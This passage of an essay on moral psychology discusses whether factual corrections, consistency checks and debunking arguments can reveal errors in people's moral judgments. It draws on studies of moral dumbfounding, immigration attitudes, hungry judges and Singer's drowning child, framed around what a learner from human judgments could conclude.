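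In a second study, Royzman and colleagues interviewed 28 students, 21 of whom disapproved. An experimenter told most of the 21 that it was "a given that no harm has occurred or will occur". Nobody changed their verdict, but many withdrew their reasons, and 15 of the 21 said at some point that they had no strong reason and just felt the act was wrong. By Haidt's criteria they were dumbfounded. Yet when the researchers asked what they actually believed, all 21 said they could not accept that there would be no bad consequences. Most of those asked about this inconsistency said they had felt pressure to drop their reasons, or had assumed that the rules of the exercise required it.

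In a third study, Royzman and colleagues spread the questions over several weeks. Of 53 students, 14 believed both that the siblings had suffered no harm and that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if it harms somebody. Only 4 of these 14 had condemned the act, compared with 32 of the other 39. The researchers interviewed the four. One changed her verdict, another gave up the principle that harmless acts are acceptable, and a third explained that he had only been reporting what society thinks. That left one student of the 53 who personally condemned the act and could not reconcile this with his other answers.

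The samples were small, and the method counted people as having a reason if they merely endorsed it. Cillian McHugh and three colleagues objected that endorsing a reason does not show that a judgment rests on it. They looked for people who also offered the reason unprompted and applied it consistently to other cases. Few did so with reasons about harm, and dumbfounding reappeared. Some people may also be condemning the siblings' character more than the act. Uhlmann and Zhu found that people could more easily justify their judgment of someone who commits a harmless but offensive act than their judgment of the act itself.

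Royzman and colleagues concede that some students may have believed in the harm because they had already condemned the act. So the experiments show that people had reasons available, but not that those reasons produced their verdicts. Settling this would require convincing people that the siblings came to no harm and then asking them again, which the second study suggests would be difficult. A learner should at least not record these answers as condemnations of harmless incest, because most of the people who gave them expected the act to cause harm.

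### When the verdict comes first

There is good evidence that people adjust their factual beliefs to suit their moral verdicts. Liu and Ditto (2013), in *What Dilemma?*, asked over 1,500 people about the death penalty, stem cell research, harsh interrogation and teaching students about condoms. They first asked whether each practice was right or wrong regardless of its consequences, then what its consequences were. On all four issues, people who thought a practice inherently wrong also tended to think it had few benefits and serious drawbacks. Similarly, in Footbridge, those who thought it wrong to push the man also thought his body was less likely to stop the trolley and that he would suffer more.

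These correlations alone could mean that people base their moral judgments on consequences, even if they say otherwise. To test this, Liu and Ditto measured people's beliefs about the death penalty before and after they read one of two essays. One argued that execution is inherently right and the other that it is inherently wrong, and neither mentioned deterrence, wrongful convictions or any other consequence. Each essay moved its readers' moral judgments in the intended direction and also changed their factual beliefs. Readers of the essay against execution became more likely to think that the death penalty kills innocent people and less likely to think that it prevents crime.

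Liu, Wojcik and Ditto, in *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, explain this as an effort to avoid conflict. It is uncomfortable to believe that a practice is wrong and also that it saves lives, and it is easier to change one's mind about whether it saves lives. They describe a similar result from Ames and Lee's study of interrogation. All participants read that the authorities had foiled a terrorist plot using both coerced and freely given information, and those who approved of harsh methods considered the coerced information more valuable. Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto, in *What is right is right*, call building such factual justifications "factualization".

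Factual beliefs may still influence moral judgments. Liu and colleagues think that people adjust both until they fit. But a learner cannot assume that a false belief caused a judgment just because the two usually occur together. If the judgment produced the belief, the fact that the belief is false is no reason to discount the judgment.

A close fit between people's values and their factual beliefs is also a reason to doubt those beliefs. Levy (2020), in *Suspiciously convenient belief*, observes that each side of a moral controversy expects its own policy to have much better results, even by standards that both sides share. The facts are unlikely to match either side's values so neatly. Levy concludes that we should be less confident in our estimates of consequences when they favour what we already think is right. So a learner that wants to know whether executions deter murder should not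 simply ask people who feel strongly about executions.

### Correcting the facts

The largest body of experiments on correcting people's factual beliefs concerns immigration. These experiments measure attitudes and policy preferences, which are not quite the same as moral judgments, but they test whether people's views depend on the beliefs they cite for them.

Americans greatly overestimate how many immigrants there are, and those who give higher estimates tend to be more hostile to immigration. *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (Hopkins, Sides and Citrin, 2016) reports experiments in four national surveys. Some people guessed how many of every 100 residents were born abroad, some learned the official figure of about 12, and some guessed and then learned the figure. All of them said whether the country should admit more or fewer immigrants, on a scale from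 1 (many more) to 5 (many fewer).

In 2006, people who guessed and then received the correction were 0.24 points more restrictive than those who only guessed. In 2008, people who were told the figure without guessing were 0.29 points less restrictive. Two surveys in 2010 repeated both treatments. In their combined results, people who were simply told the figure were 0.10 points more restrictive than those who guessed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The correction also had no clear effect on the quarter of respondents with the highest guesses, who typically guessed about 50%.

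The published version of *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* covers seven experiments over 11 years. Learning the true figure lowered people's estimates, so they cannot all have ignored the correction, but it did little to change their attitudes. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that exaggerated estimates may result from hostility rather than cause it. People may also not know whether 12 in 100 is a lot, just as the shoppers in the bird study may not have known what to make of 20,000 waterfowl.

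Facts about what immigrants are like may affect attitudes more than facts about how many there are. Grigorieff, Roth and Ubfal, in *Does information change attitudes toward immigrants?*, summarise experiments in which some Americans read five statistics, including immigrants' rates of unemployment and imprisonment. Their attitudes towards immigrants improved, but their policy preferences did not change overall, though Republicans became more willing to accept legal immigration. Dolan (2020), in *Researchers uncover a simple way to positively affect attitudes towards immigration*, reports that the effects lasted at least a month.

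Newer studies of whether information changes attitudes to immigration have had mixed results. Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2025), in *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, gave Americans accurate information about how much Mexican immigrants use welfare, and it had little effect. They connect this with motivated reasoning and "shifting goalposts", where someone who loses one objection to immigration may turn to another. But *Immigration is difficult* (2025) found that informing voters about immigration policy made their views more favourable.

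In another positive result, Miske found that correcting misconceptions about how the authorities administer the death penalty reduced support for it, even though one might expect facts to be irrelevant to people who think that murderers deserve to die. This is compatible with Liu and Ditto's essay experiment, since moral argument can change people's factual beliefs and facts can also change their moral views.

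So a learner cannot work out how someone would judge with better information just by removing the false beliefs that person mentions. Correcting those beliefs sometimes changes the judgment a good deal and sometimes hardly at all, so the learner has to check each case.

### Misjudging who feels pain

False beliefs about pain could distort many moral judgments if they are common. In *Which causes of moral beliefs matter?*, O'Neill (2015) argues that sympathy regularly produces such beliefs. By "sympathy" she means the emotional process by which we pick out who is in pain. When we pick out the wrong people, we also misjudge whom we ought to help.

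People sometimes fail to sympathise with real pain. O'Neill cites evidence that people often empathise less with members of other groups, and a study in which white participants attributed less pain to Black people. People also sympathise with robots, which feel no pain. Those who watched videos of a robot being treated violently were more physically aroused, and expressed more empathy for it, than those who watched one being treated kindly. In another experiment, people destroyed a robot when instructed to, but some protested that it was innocent. Soldiers have reportedly risked their lives to rescue robots.

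O'Neill concludes that we should be less confident in any moral belief that depends on what sympathy leads us to believe about pain, at least until we know when sympathy misleads us. She suggests that this might apply to the belief that we should avoid stepping on insects, or that we should keep patients in a persistent vegetative state alive.

The evidence about outsiders is more troubling than the evidence about robots. Someone can feel sorry for a robot, as for a character in a film, without believing that it suffers. O'Neill acknowledges that her argument depends on people going from emotional responses to beliefs. The soldiers might show that some people do, but a soldier could also risk his life for a robot out of attachment to it. By contrast, the participants who underestimated Black people's pain were stating a belief.

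This kind of diagnosis has an advantage over those that rely on morally irrelevant factors. Researchers can often investigate pain independently, through injuries, behaviour and physiology. If they establish that people underestimate an outsider's pain, a learner knows to raise the estimate without first deciding how much help the outsider deserves.

### Whether the diagnosis is morally neutral

Yeo, in *Defusing the Regress Challenge to Debunking Arguments*, says that arguments like O'Neill's do not seem to rely on other moral judgments, because they criticise our ability to track non-moral truths. This may suggest that facts alone could discredit moral judgments, but O'Neill is more cautious. She wants to avoid substantial normative commitments, but in the case of sympathy she makes what she calls a "substantial moral assumption" for the sake of argument. She assumes that if sympathy helps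 us reach true moral beliefs, it does so by picking out those who are in pain.

Someone might reject this because perhaps sympathy is valuable for making us gentle or binding us to the people around us, in which case a mistake about a robot's feelings matters less. Few people would deny that pain is often morally relevant, so O'Neill's assumption is much less controversial than most of the judgments it could help correct. But a learner with no moral beliefs could not use her argument, because it would have no reason to check people's beliefs about pain before their beliefs about anything else. For example, the woman who condemned shearing may also be wrong about the age of the sheep, but nobody would revise her verdict because of that.

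The learner could try to use the judge's own principles. It would then need to know only what she considers relevant, which is a fact about her psychology. If she condemns shearing because she thinks it hurts, and it doesn't, her judgment is unsupported by her own standards. This helps, but it doesn't correct the standards themselves. A man may think that members of a despised group deserve to suffer. If he learns that a punishment hurts them more than he supposed, he will approve of it more strongly, so the better information makes his judgment morally worse.

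A description of the facts may itself contain moral judgments. Some students objected that the siblings Julie and Mark *could have* harmed themselves or their families. The experimenter told students that the two came to no harm, meaning no actual damage, but whether to count such a risk as a harm is partly a moral question. Similarly, "innocent" can mean either that someone did not commit a crime or that he bears no blame for it.

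Moral considerations also affect how people use words like "cause" and "intend", even though these words sound more factual. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment about a young man who has a traffic accident while hurrying home. People thought he was more of a cause of the accident if he was hurrying to hide cocaine from his parents than if he was hurrying to hide their anniversary present. In other experiments, people were more likely to call a side effect intentional if it was bad than if it was good. So if a learner asks people for a factual report of who did what, their answers may already include some of the moral judgments it was trying to check.

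### What we would want if we knew everything

Some philosophers have tried to avoid the problem of choosing facts by imagining a person who knows all of them. Full-information theories say that something is good for you if you would want it when fully informed. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly reflects on the relevant information. He hoped to keep this process free of values, so he ruled out using evaluative language or exerting authority, and he counted any information as relevant if thinking about it would affect what the person wants.

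Peter Railton changed the question slightly. He asks what your fully informed self would want you to want in your actual situation. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, without realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A better-informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids instead. Brandt and Railton both extended their theories to morality. Brandt asked which moral code fully informed people would support for their society, while Railton asked what would be rational if we counted everyone's interests equally. Counting interests equally is a moral choice that more information does not by itself require.

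Brandt's causal test counts too much information as relevant. Allan Gibbard pointed out that someone who thinks vividly enough about what happens inside people's digestive systems might lose all desire to eat with them. The information is accurate and would change what he wants, but it gives him no good reason to dine alone. A person's verdict may also depend on how vividly the facts are presented. He might judge a slaughterhouse differently after reading a paragraph about how it works, seeing a photograph or spending a day on the killing floor. If we call the paragraph too dull or the visit too upsetting, we are already judging how much the animals' deaths should affect us.

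Sobel argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the approach is unworkable. To compare the lives open to you, your informed self would have to know what each is like from the inside. But living one life changes how you experience the next. Someone who remembers a dozen careers in a dozen cities cannot find out what it is like to live contentedly in one village, knowing nothing else. She could forget each life before starting another, but to compare them she would have to recover all the memories at once, and one mind might not be able to do this without distorting them.

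Connie Rosati added that how a life feels depends on one's personality, so an informed self who could appreciate very different lives would need traits that no single person combines. She might also be so unlike you that her wishes would have no obvious authority over you. Railton's version is meant to help with this by having the informed self advise you about your life instead of choosing her own. But you could still ask why you should take advice from somebody who no longer shares your outlook.

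These objections are much weaker against small corrections. The woman who learns one fact about sheep remains the same person, and she can judge for herself whether it matters. A learner would have trouble predicting what she would think after learning everything, because the prediction would depend on choices about order, vividness and personality that no fact about her settles.

### Disagreement that survives the facts

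Correcting factual errors would help a learner most if people who agreed about the facts also agreed about morality. According to Smyth (2021), nearly every prominent moral realist who has written about moral disagreement attributes much of it to different beliefs about non-moral matters. Some realists predict that fully informed and rational people would come to agree about morality.

John Doris and Alexandra Plakias argued in 2008 that the evidence suggests otherwise. One of their cases comes from Brandt, who had studied the ethics of the Hopi in Arizona. Hopi children sometimes caught birds and tied them to strings as playthings. The play was rough and the birds usually soon died, but the adults did not object. Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain this, but his informants did not think that birds were incapable of pain or that the birds would be rewarded in an afterlife.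 The Hopi and people who would object to the play seemed to disagree about how much an animal's pain matters.

Another case is a story about a town with a history of ethnic violence. Someone from a minority group has committed a murder, and a mob will attack the whole group unless officials quickly punish someone. The officials can prevent the riot by framing an innocent member of the group. Kaiping Peng and several colleagues, including Doris, gave the story to Americans of European descent and to people in China. The Chinese participants were less likely to think it wrong to frame an innocent person.

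Since everyone read the same story, Doris and Plakias doubt that the difference is about facts. But Royzman and colleagues have shown that people do not always believe what they read in a story. The Americans may have been quicker to assume that the truth would come out and start a worse riot. A realist could also attribute the difference to partiality or some other fault in reasoning. The Hopi case is stronger here because Brandt asked people what they believed. However, he was one observer with a limited number of informants.

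Doris and Stich, in *As a Matter of Fact*, complain that philosophers too often ignore evidence of this kind. Smyth goes further and argues that ignorance of non-moral facts almost never explains the disagreements that should worry realists. The 2023 dissertation *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* rejects the related reply that the two sides have the same underlying values.

Researchers have tested few of these disputes properly, by establishing what each side believes, correcting the errors, and asking for the verdicts again. Even so, a learner would be rash to assume that the remaining disagreement will disappear once everyone knows enough. If two people both know that the bird suffers but only one of them minds, the learner will have to look for the mistake somewhere other than in their factual beliefs.

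## Moral judgments that conflict with one another

Even when someone has her facts right, we can look for mistakes by comparing her judgments with each other, as we did with the judge's sentences for the two boys. How much a learner can conclude from a conflict depends on the kind of conflict.

### Four kinds of conflict

A moral principle can contradict a verdict about a particular case. A man who believes that lying is always wrong, but also that his grandmother was right to lie to the soldiers searching her house, must be mistaken about one or the other. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, cite evidence that people who notice such a conflict sometimes change the verdict. Philosophers often reject the principle instead, treating a confident verdict as a counterexample to it.

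Different verdicts on two cases contradict each other only if we add that the cases are alike. Kumar and May imagine Dana, who tells Frank that if he condemns dog fighting he should also condemn factory farming, because it inflicts similar harms on animals. Frank can change his mind about either practice or find a morally relevant difference that Dana has missed. He is inconsistent only if he admits there is no such difference and still treats the cases differently. This kind of argument is called consistency reasoning, and lawyers use it as much as philosophers do.

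Moral comparisons can also form a cycle. For example, three patients might need the same kidney. Ana would gain 20 years of life, has one child and has waited one year. Ben would gain 10 years, has two children and has waited three years. Cara would gain 15 years, has no children and has waited five years. A doctor who favours whichever patient does better on most of these three measures will prefer Ben to Ana, Cara to Ben, and Ana to Cara. Whoever gets the kidney, the doctor must think that somebody else had a stronger claim. Larry Temkin and a few other philosophers have argued that "better than" can form a cycle, but most philosophers regard a cycle as proof that at least one of the comparisons is mistaken.

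Lastly, a person may answer the same moral question differently at different times. We expect a reason from someone who calls capital punishment immoral today and acceptable tomorrow, though, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong remark, nobody criticises a diner for ordering pasta one day and pizza the next.

### Are people's trade-offs coherent?

In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) looked for circular judgments in a dilemma about war. Country A is certain to defeat country B. It can bomb B's civilians to make B surrender sooner, and the more civilians it kills, the fewer soldiers die. In one version, 6 million soldiers will die if A does not bomb, and every million civilians killed saves 2 million soldiers. Participants chose the combination of deaths that felt morally right to them.

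Each of 1,745 American adults judged 21 versions with different numbers, once under each of two stories. In one story, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In the other, either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered.

Guzmán and colleagues checked the answers against the generalized axiom of revealed preference, which economists use to test whether a person's choices could all come from one consistent ranking. Choosing an option reveals that you rank it at least as high as every other available option. You violate the axiom if your choices reveal, directly or through a chain of comparisons, that you rank x at least as high as y, and also that you rank y higher than x.

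For example, one version of the dilemma offers a choice between saving 7 million soldiers but no civilians, and saving 3 million soldiers and 1 million civilians. Someone who picks the second option ranks it at least as high as the first. Another version offers a choice between saving 6 million soldiers but no civilians, and saving 4 million soldiers and 1 million civilians. The first option now saves a million fewer soldiers and the second saves a million more, so if she switches to the first, her choices conflict.

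A participant could violate the axiom up to 152 times within one story. Simulated participants who answered at random typically violated it 61 times. Simulated participants who responded to the numbers as real people did on average, but otherwise answered at random, typically violated it 45 times. Depending on the story, 71% to 78% of the real participants never violated it.

Some of them chose the same extreme every time, such as never killing a civilian, which makes it easy to be consistent. But 71% of participants chose a compromise at least once, killing some civilians to save some of the soldiers. In each story, about 60% of the people who compromised also had no violations.

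People also changed their answers sensibly when the story changed. On average, they were willing to kill more civilians if the civilians had supported the war, and fewer if the soldiers had volunteered. Across all 21 versions, 69% of participants never changed their answers in the wrong direction. So people can judge two cases differently without being inconsistent if they have a relevant reason.

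Guzmán and colleagues infer that an unconscious mental system weighs the conflicting values and selects the best option, because they think nobody could deliberately keep track of so many comparisons. Greene, whose dual-process theory they reject, criticised the study. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues answered in *Reply to Greene* (2023) that no version of his theory can explain why people who compromise are so consistent.

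But a simple conscious rule can also produce consistent compromises. Someone who always saves half of the soldiers and half of the civilians is in effect maximizing the number of soldiers saved times the number of civilians saved, so apart from rounding, she will never violate the axiom. The participants cannot all have used this rule, because the share of soldiers they saved rose when each civilian death saved more soldiers. Still, the test does not show how anyone reached their answers.

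According to this study, people who feel torn between two values may still weigh them in an orderly way. The test doesn't show whether they give each value the right weight, since someone who gave no weight at all to the soldiers' lives would pass it perfectly.

### The same question a week later

The participants in the war study finished in about 15 minutes, so we know only that people can be consistent in one sitting. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked 288 people, nearly all of them British, to judge six dilemmas in which somebody could sacrifice one person to save five. They answered on a scale from 1 (definitely should do it) to 7 (definitely should not do it). Six to eight days later, they judged the same dilemmas again on the same scale, with new names for the characters.

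The two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.66. People changed 49% of their ratings, and 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint, moving by an average of 3.6 points. Over half of the participants reversed themselves on at least one of the six dilemmas. Two opposite verdicts on the same act cannot both be right, so at least one answer in each reversed pair was wrong, or at least 7% of all answers.

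It is reasonable to change one's mind after thinking harder or hearing a good argument. To find out whether this explained the changed answers, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong questioned 241 of the participants a third time. People who had changed an answer once were more likely to change it again, which suggests that they had not settled on a better view. Only 16% said that they had changed their mind about any dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it, and these people accounted for less than a fifth of the changes. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge that some of the other changes may be due to carelessness with the survey.

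Sacrificial dilemmas are far-fetched, but hospitals do have to decide which patients receive kidneys. Participants in studies by Boerstler and colleagues, each with fewer than 50 people, chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, and changed their answers to controversial cases about 10% to 18% of the time. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025, *Moral Change or Noise?*) repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, described by eight features such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session.

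People departed from their own usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the features were evenly divided. These percentages understate how often a person's answers to the same pair conflict. If someone departs from her usual answer at random 20% of the time, two of her answers will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2).

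Keswani and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less the two models' predictions about new patients matched. This is compatible with the war study, because a person could weigh values coherently at any one time but change the weights over time.

A learner then has to decide which week's answers to believe, or whether to average them. The later answers are probably better if the person has reflected in the meantime, but if she was tired on one of the days, the learner cannot tell from the dates alone which answers to trust. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. These participants may have worked out what mattered, or they may have been getting bored, and their choices alone do not show which.

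### The consistency debunking schema

Conflict becomes more informative when we know its cause. Kumar and May combine consistency reasoning with experiments in what they call a debunking consistency argument. It concerns a person, S, who judges two similar cases differently, and a difference between the cases, D:

1. D is the main basis for S's different moral beliefs about the two cases.
2. D is morally irrelevant.
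3. So S is unjustified in holding one or both of the beliefs.

The first premise is empirical and the second is normative. Kumar and May think this kind of argument can escape the debunker's dilemma because it challenges only a pair of beliefs. Psychologists can seldom discover every cause of a moral belief, but an experiment that changes one feature of a case is well suited to finding out why two beliefs differ. If Frank condemns dog fighting and accepts factory farming only because dogs are familiar to him and farm animals are not, he has no good reason to treat the cases differently. His belief about dog fighting may have many other causes, but they don't affect the argument if they apply equally to farm animals.

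The argument depends on describing the difference between the two cases correctly. Someone who supports affirmative action for Black people but not for White people may seem to be responding to skin colour, which is irrelevant. Kumar and May think it more likely that she is responding to how society has treated the two groups and to the discrimination they still face. Described that way, the difference may well be relevant, and the argument against her fails.

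### Hungry judges

Kumar and May apply their schema to the parole study mentioned earlier, by Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso. According to Columbia Business School's *How Extraneous Factors Impact Judicial Decisionmaking* (2011), the study covered more than 1,000 decisions that eight experienced Israeli judges made on 50 days over ten months. The judges worked in three sessions a day, separated by a morning snack and lunch. They granted about 65% of requests at the start of each session and almost none at the end. Danziger and colleagues suggested that judges get mentally tired and fall back on the easy option of refusing parole.

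If hunger or fatigue explains why judges grant parole to one prisoner and deny it to another, the judges are not justified in believing that only the first deserves it. This would not settle whether hungry judges are too harsh or fed ones too lenient. But there are good reasons to doubt that hunger or fatigue explains the difference.

Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings and learned that the order of cases was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in a session, and they are less likely to get parole wherever they appear in the order. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained when they controlled for legal representation, though they did not report whether it was as steep.

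Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, showed that even a fair judge could produce much the same pattern. Decisions to grant parole took 7.4 minutes on average, while refusals took 5.2. Suppose the judge avoids starting a case that looks likely to run into her break. With five minutes left, she would have time for 46% of the cases that end in refusal but only 12% of those that end in parole. Since 36% of all requests succeed, only about 13% of the cases she still has time for would end in parole. She would leave the longer cases until after the break, raising the success rate at the start of the next session. When Glöckner simulated such a judge, the success rate fell by about as much as it did in the real data.

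Glöckner's explanation assumes that the judge, or somebody who organises her work, can roughly guess how long a case will take, but Danziger and colleagues say that the judges did not know the details of a case in advance. The decline disappeared from the basic simulation when Glöckner removed this foresight. It returned when he made each ruling slightly dependent on the one before and, as Danziger and colleagues had done, left out the last 5% of cases in each session. The simulations show that the published figures probably exaggerate the effect of hunger, but they do not rule out that it had some effect.

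The size of the decline is also suspicious. Glöckner calculates that a drop from 65% to 5% corresponds to d = 1.96, whereas a test for mental depletion by 23 laboratories found an average effect of only 0.04. Nautilus' *Impossibly Hungry Judges* argues that no psychological mechanism could produce so large an effect and that psychologists should stop citing the study. That goes too far, since a day of real hearings may exhaust people more than a laboratory task does, but a learner should not treat hunger as an established cause of harsh decisions. Some legal writers have cited the study to support automated decision aids. Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, warns against this because the effect is in doubt.

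A much larger study, *Ramadan fasting increases leniency in judges from Pakistan and India* (Mehmood, Seror and Chen, 2023), examined about half a million cases and 10,000 judges and found something like the opposite. *Judges fasting for Ramadan are more lenient* (2023), a news report on the research, says that Muslim judges acquitted around 40% more often during Ramadan than at other times, while non-Muslim judges showed no such increase. With each additional hour of fasting, Muslim judges became 10% more likely to acquit.

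A religious fast involves more than an empty stomach, so this study does not refute the claim about Israeli parole judges. It is more useful as an example of how a learner might find out which way to correct a judgment. Mehmood and colleagues report that longer fasting went with fewer appeals and fewer reversals, and that the extra leniency was not followed by more reoffending. This is some evidence that the judges were too harsh when they were not fasting. That inference depends on the assumption that higher courts are a good guide to which verdicts are right, and on the moral view that punishing people is pointless or unfair if letting them go does no harm.

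### The drowning child

Peter Singer's 1972 article *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* makes a well-known consistency argument. If you walk past a shallow pond and see a child drowning, you ought to wade in, even though you will ruin your clothes. Singer argues that you also ought to donate roughly the price of those clothes to save a starving child in a distant country. Most people accept the first claim and resist the second, so to be consistent they need to find a morally relevant difference between the two cases.

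We can use probabilities to see how such an argument should change someone's mind. These three claims cannot all be true:

1. You must save the child in the pond.
2. You may decline to donate when a donation would save a distant child at the same cost.
3. There is no morally relevant difference between the two cases.

Suppose a woman has never compared the cases, and her credences (degrees of confidence) in the three claims are 0.95, 0.70 and 0.90. If we treat the claims as independent, the probability that all three are true is 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.90, or about 0.60. She now learns that they can't all be true, so she has to discard that 0.60 and scale up the remaining 0.40 or so.

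Before she learned this, the probability that claim 2 was true and at least one of the others false was 0.70 – 0.5985, or about 0.10. Dividing this by the remaining 0.40 gives her a new credence of about 0.25 in claim 2. The same calculation gives 0.88 for claim 1 and 0.75 for claim 3. The table also gives the results for a man who starts with the first two credences swapped, and for a third person who is less sure that the cases are alike.

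| Claim | The woman | First two credences swapped | Less sure the cases are alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| You must save the child in the pond | 0.95 → 0.88 | 0.70 → 0.25 | 0.95 → 0.93 |
| You may decline to donate | 0.70 → 0.25 | 0.95 → 0.88 | 0.70 → 0.55 |
| There is no relevant difference | 0.90 → 0.75 | 0.90 → 0.75 | 0.50 → 0.25 |

The woman comes to agree with Singer that she probably ought to donate. The man hears the same argument and concludes that he probably has no duty to save the drowning child. The third person still thinks it slightly more likely than not that she is permitted not to donate, and is now fairly confident that there is a relevant difference between the two cases, though she may not be able to name it.

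Even these results depend on treating the claims as independent. Without that assumption, if three claims cannot all be true, the laws of probability require only that the credences in them add up to no more than 2. The woman's added up to 2.55, so she could have fixed them by reducing her confidence about the pond to 0.40 and leaving the other two alone. Independence is also doubtful in practice. Someone might feel free to decline because she senses a difference between the cases, and then her credences in the second and third claims are connected.

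### Does distance explain the difference?

Singer can challenge people to name a relevant difference between the cases without knowing why they judge them differently. Kumar and May turn his challenge into a debunking argument by adding an empirical premise from Jay Musen's honours thesis at Harvard. They say Musen's experiments suggest that people treat the cases differently merely because one child is near and the other is far away. Most of us think distance by itself is irrelevant, so if Musen is right, people have no good reason for treating the cases differently.

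The pond and the distant famine differ in many ways besides distance. At the pond you can see the child, you can save her yourself, and you may be the only person there. To test distance alone, we need cases that differ only in distance. The lecture notes *Debunking Arguments* reproduce such a pair from the philosopher Frances Kamm. In both, many children are drowning in a foreign country you are visiting, and only you can save one of them, by putting the $500 you are carrying into a machine that operates rescue equipment. In the first case you are walking past the pond, and in the second the children are in a distant part of the country.

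In 2013, Jonas Nagel and Michael Waldmann published experiments that tried to separate distance from the factors that usually accompany it. According to the lecture notes, their work shows that distance does not explain why people judge near and far cases differently. If so, the debunking version of the argument fails because its first premise is false. Musen's result might be due to one of the other differences.

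Singer's original challenge still stands, but it becomes harder to assess. If people are responding to whether anybody else could help, for instance, we have to ask whether that matters morally, and it is much less obviously irrelevant than distance. Donors also face an endless demand, since there will be another child to help tomorrow, while few people come across more than one drowning child in their lives. Someone who thinks this difference matters should start with a lower credence in claim 3, like the third person in the table.

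### Reflective equilibrium

Many philosophers deal with these conflicts by a method that John Rawls named reflective equilibrium. You begin with your judgments about particular cases and look for principles that would explain them. Where a principle and a judgment clash, you revise whichever seems less credible on reflection, taking into account any relevant broader theories. You then check whether the revision has caused new conflicts, and continue revising any of your judgments, principles or theories until they all fit together.

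Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that the method requires reasonably stable judgments. Someone whose judgments change from week to week for no reason might reach different equilibria in March and April.

A more serious objection is that a set of judgments can be consistent and still all be wrong. Our judge could remove her inconsistency by adopting the principle that White boys deserve more mercy. The two sentences she gave would then fit her principle, and no further search for contradictions would expose the mistake. Richard Brandt argued that making beliefs coherent does not justify them unless some of them were credible to begin with.

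Brandt is right about this. Judgments that come from the same prejudice will agree with each other whether or not they are true, just as labels from people who share a bias will.

Rawls's method includes a partial safeguard. It starts only from considered judgments, which exclude those that people make hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. This would remove some errors, but many people have held racist views calmly, confidently and with nothing obvious to gain.

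Norman Daniels replied that we should seek a wide equilibrium, which also has to fit rival moral theories and what we know about people and societies. This helps when a bad moral outlook depends on false beliefs about the facts. People who defended slavery often claimed that the enslaved were incapable of governing themselves, and anyone who learns that this is false has to find other grounds for much of the defence. It helps less with someone who knows the facts and does not care about the victims.

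Other defenders of reflective equilibrium make Street's point that we can criticise a moral judgment only by relying on other moral judgments, so there is no alternative to starting with them. Brandt tried to find one in cognitive psychotherapy, with the difficulties we have seen. If these defenders are right, we cannot fault reflective equilibrium for starting with moral judgments, but people who start with bad ones may still end up with bad ones.

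### Likeness and starting confidence

Logic alone can reveal only outright contradictions, so a learner needs moral assumptions to find other conflicts. Any two cases differ in countless ways, so calling them alike requires a moral judgment about which differences matter. The war study also required the moral assumption, which few would dispute, that it is better to save more people from one group if nobody in the other group dies as a result. When somebody answers the same question twice, the learner has to assume that nothing relevant changed in between.

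To decide which of two conflicting judgments should change, the learner also needs an initial confidence in each. It could try to estimate these without making moral judgments of its own, by asking people how sure they are or observing how often they repeat an answer. In the kidney study, people changed their answers more often on pairs where their other choices suggested a weak preference, so the stability of an answer seems to be some evidence of confidence.

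But a firm judgment can be mistaken. A bigot's verdicts may vary less from week to week than a conscientious juror's. If the judge is surer that the Black boy deserves prison than that the White boy deserves probation, a learner that relies on her confidence will conclude that both boys belong in prison.

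## Whether a diagnosis can be justified without prior moral knowledge

All the diagnoses so far have needed a normative premise, which the learner has to get from somewhere. In 2016 the philosopher Regina Rini argued that people who use psychology to discredit particular moral judgments can never finish justifying their normative premises.

### The Loop experiment

Loop is a trolley case that Thomson uses as a counterexample to the doctrine of double effect. The second track leads back to the five people, and only the body of the person on that track stops the trolley from reaching them.

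In *Putting the Trolley in Order*, Liao, Wiegmann and colleagues (2011) found that participants were more likely to accept turning the trolley in Loop if they had just read Switch than if they had just read Push. In Switch, the second track doesn't lead back to the first, and in Push, pressing a button moves a bystander into the trolley's path. According to Yeo, participants also answered differently if they read Loop before any other case. Liao and colleagues conclude that philosophers should not treat intuitions about Loop as good evidence.

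Yeo sets out the argument roughly as follows:

1. The process that produces people's intuitions about Loop responds to the order of the cases, and learning does not explain why.
2. A process that responds to order in this way does not track moral truth.
3. So intuitions about Loop have lost their standing as evidence.

Critics could dispute the first step, as we saw with other order effects. Rini challenges the second step, and that challenge would remain even if Liao and colleagues had ruled out learning.

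### Rini's regress

According to Yeo, Rini thinks we know from considering particular acts that moral truth doesn't depend on the order in which we read about them. We can't accept that an act is wrong when we read about it first and permissible when we read about it second. We find the same with other acts, and so we generalise. Rini calls the judgments that support a debunker's premise the basis set.

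Rini compares the debunker to someone who wants to know whether a cat can recognise spiders. We might put spiders at different heights or where they are hard to see, try balls of dust as well, and watch whether the cat pounces. But to score the test, we have to know which objects are spiders. She thinks we likewise have to judge for ourselves which acts are right and wrong before we can say whether a psychological process tracks moral truth.

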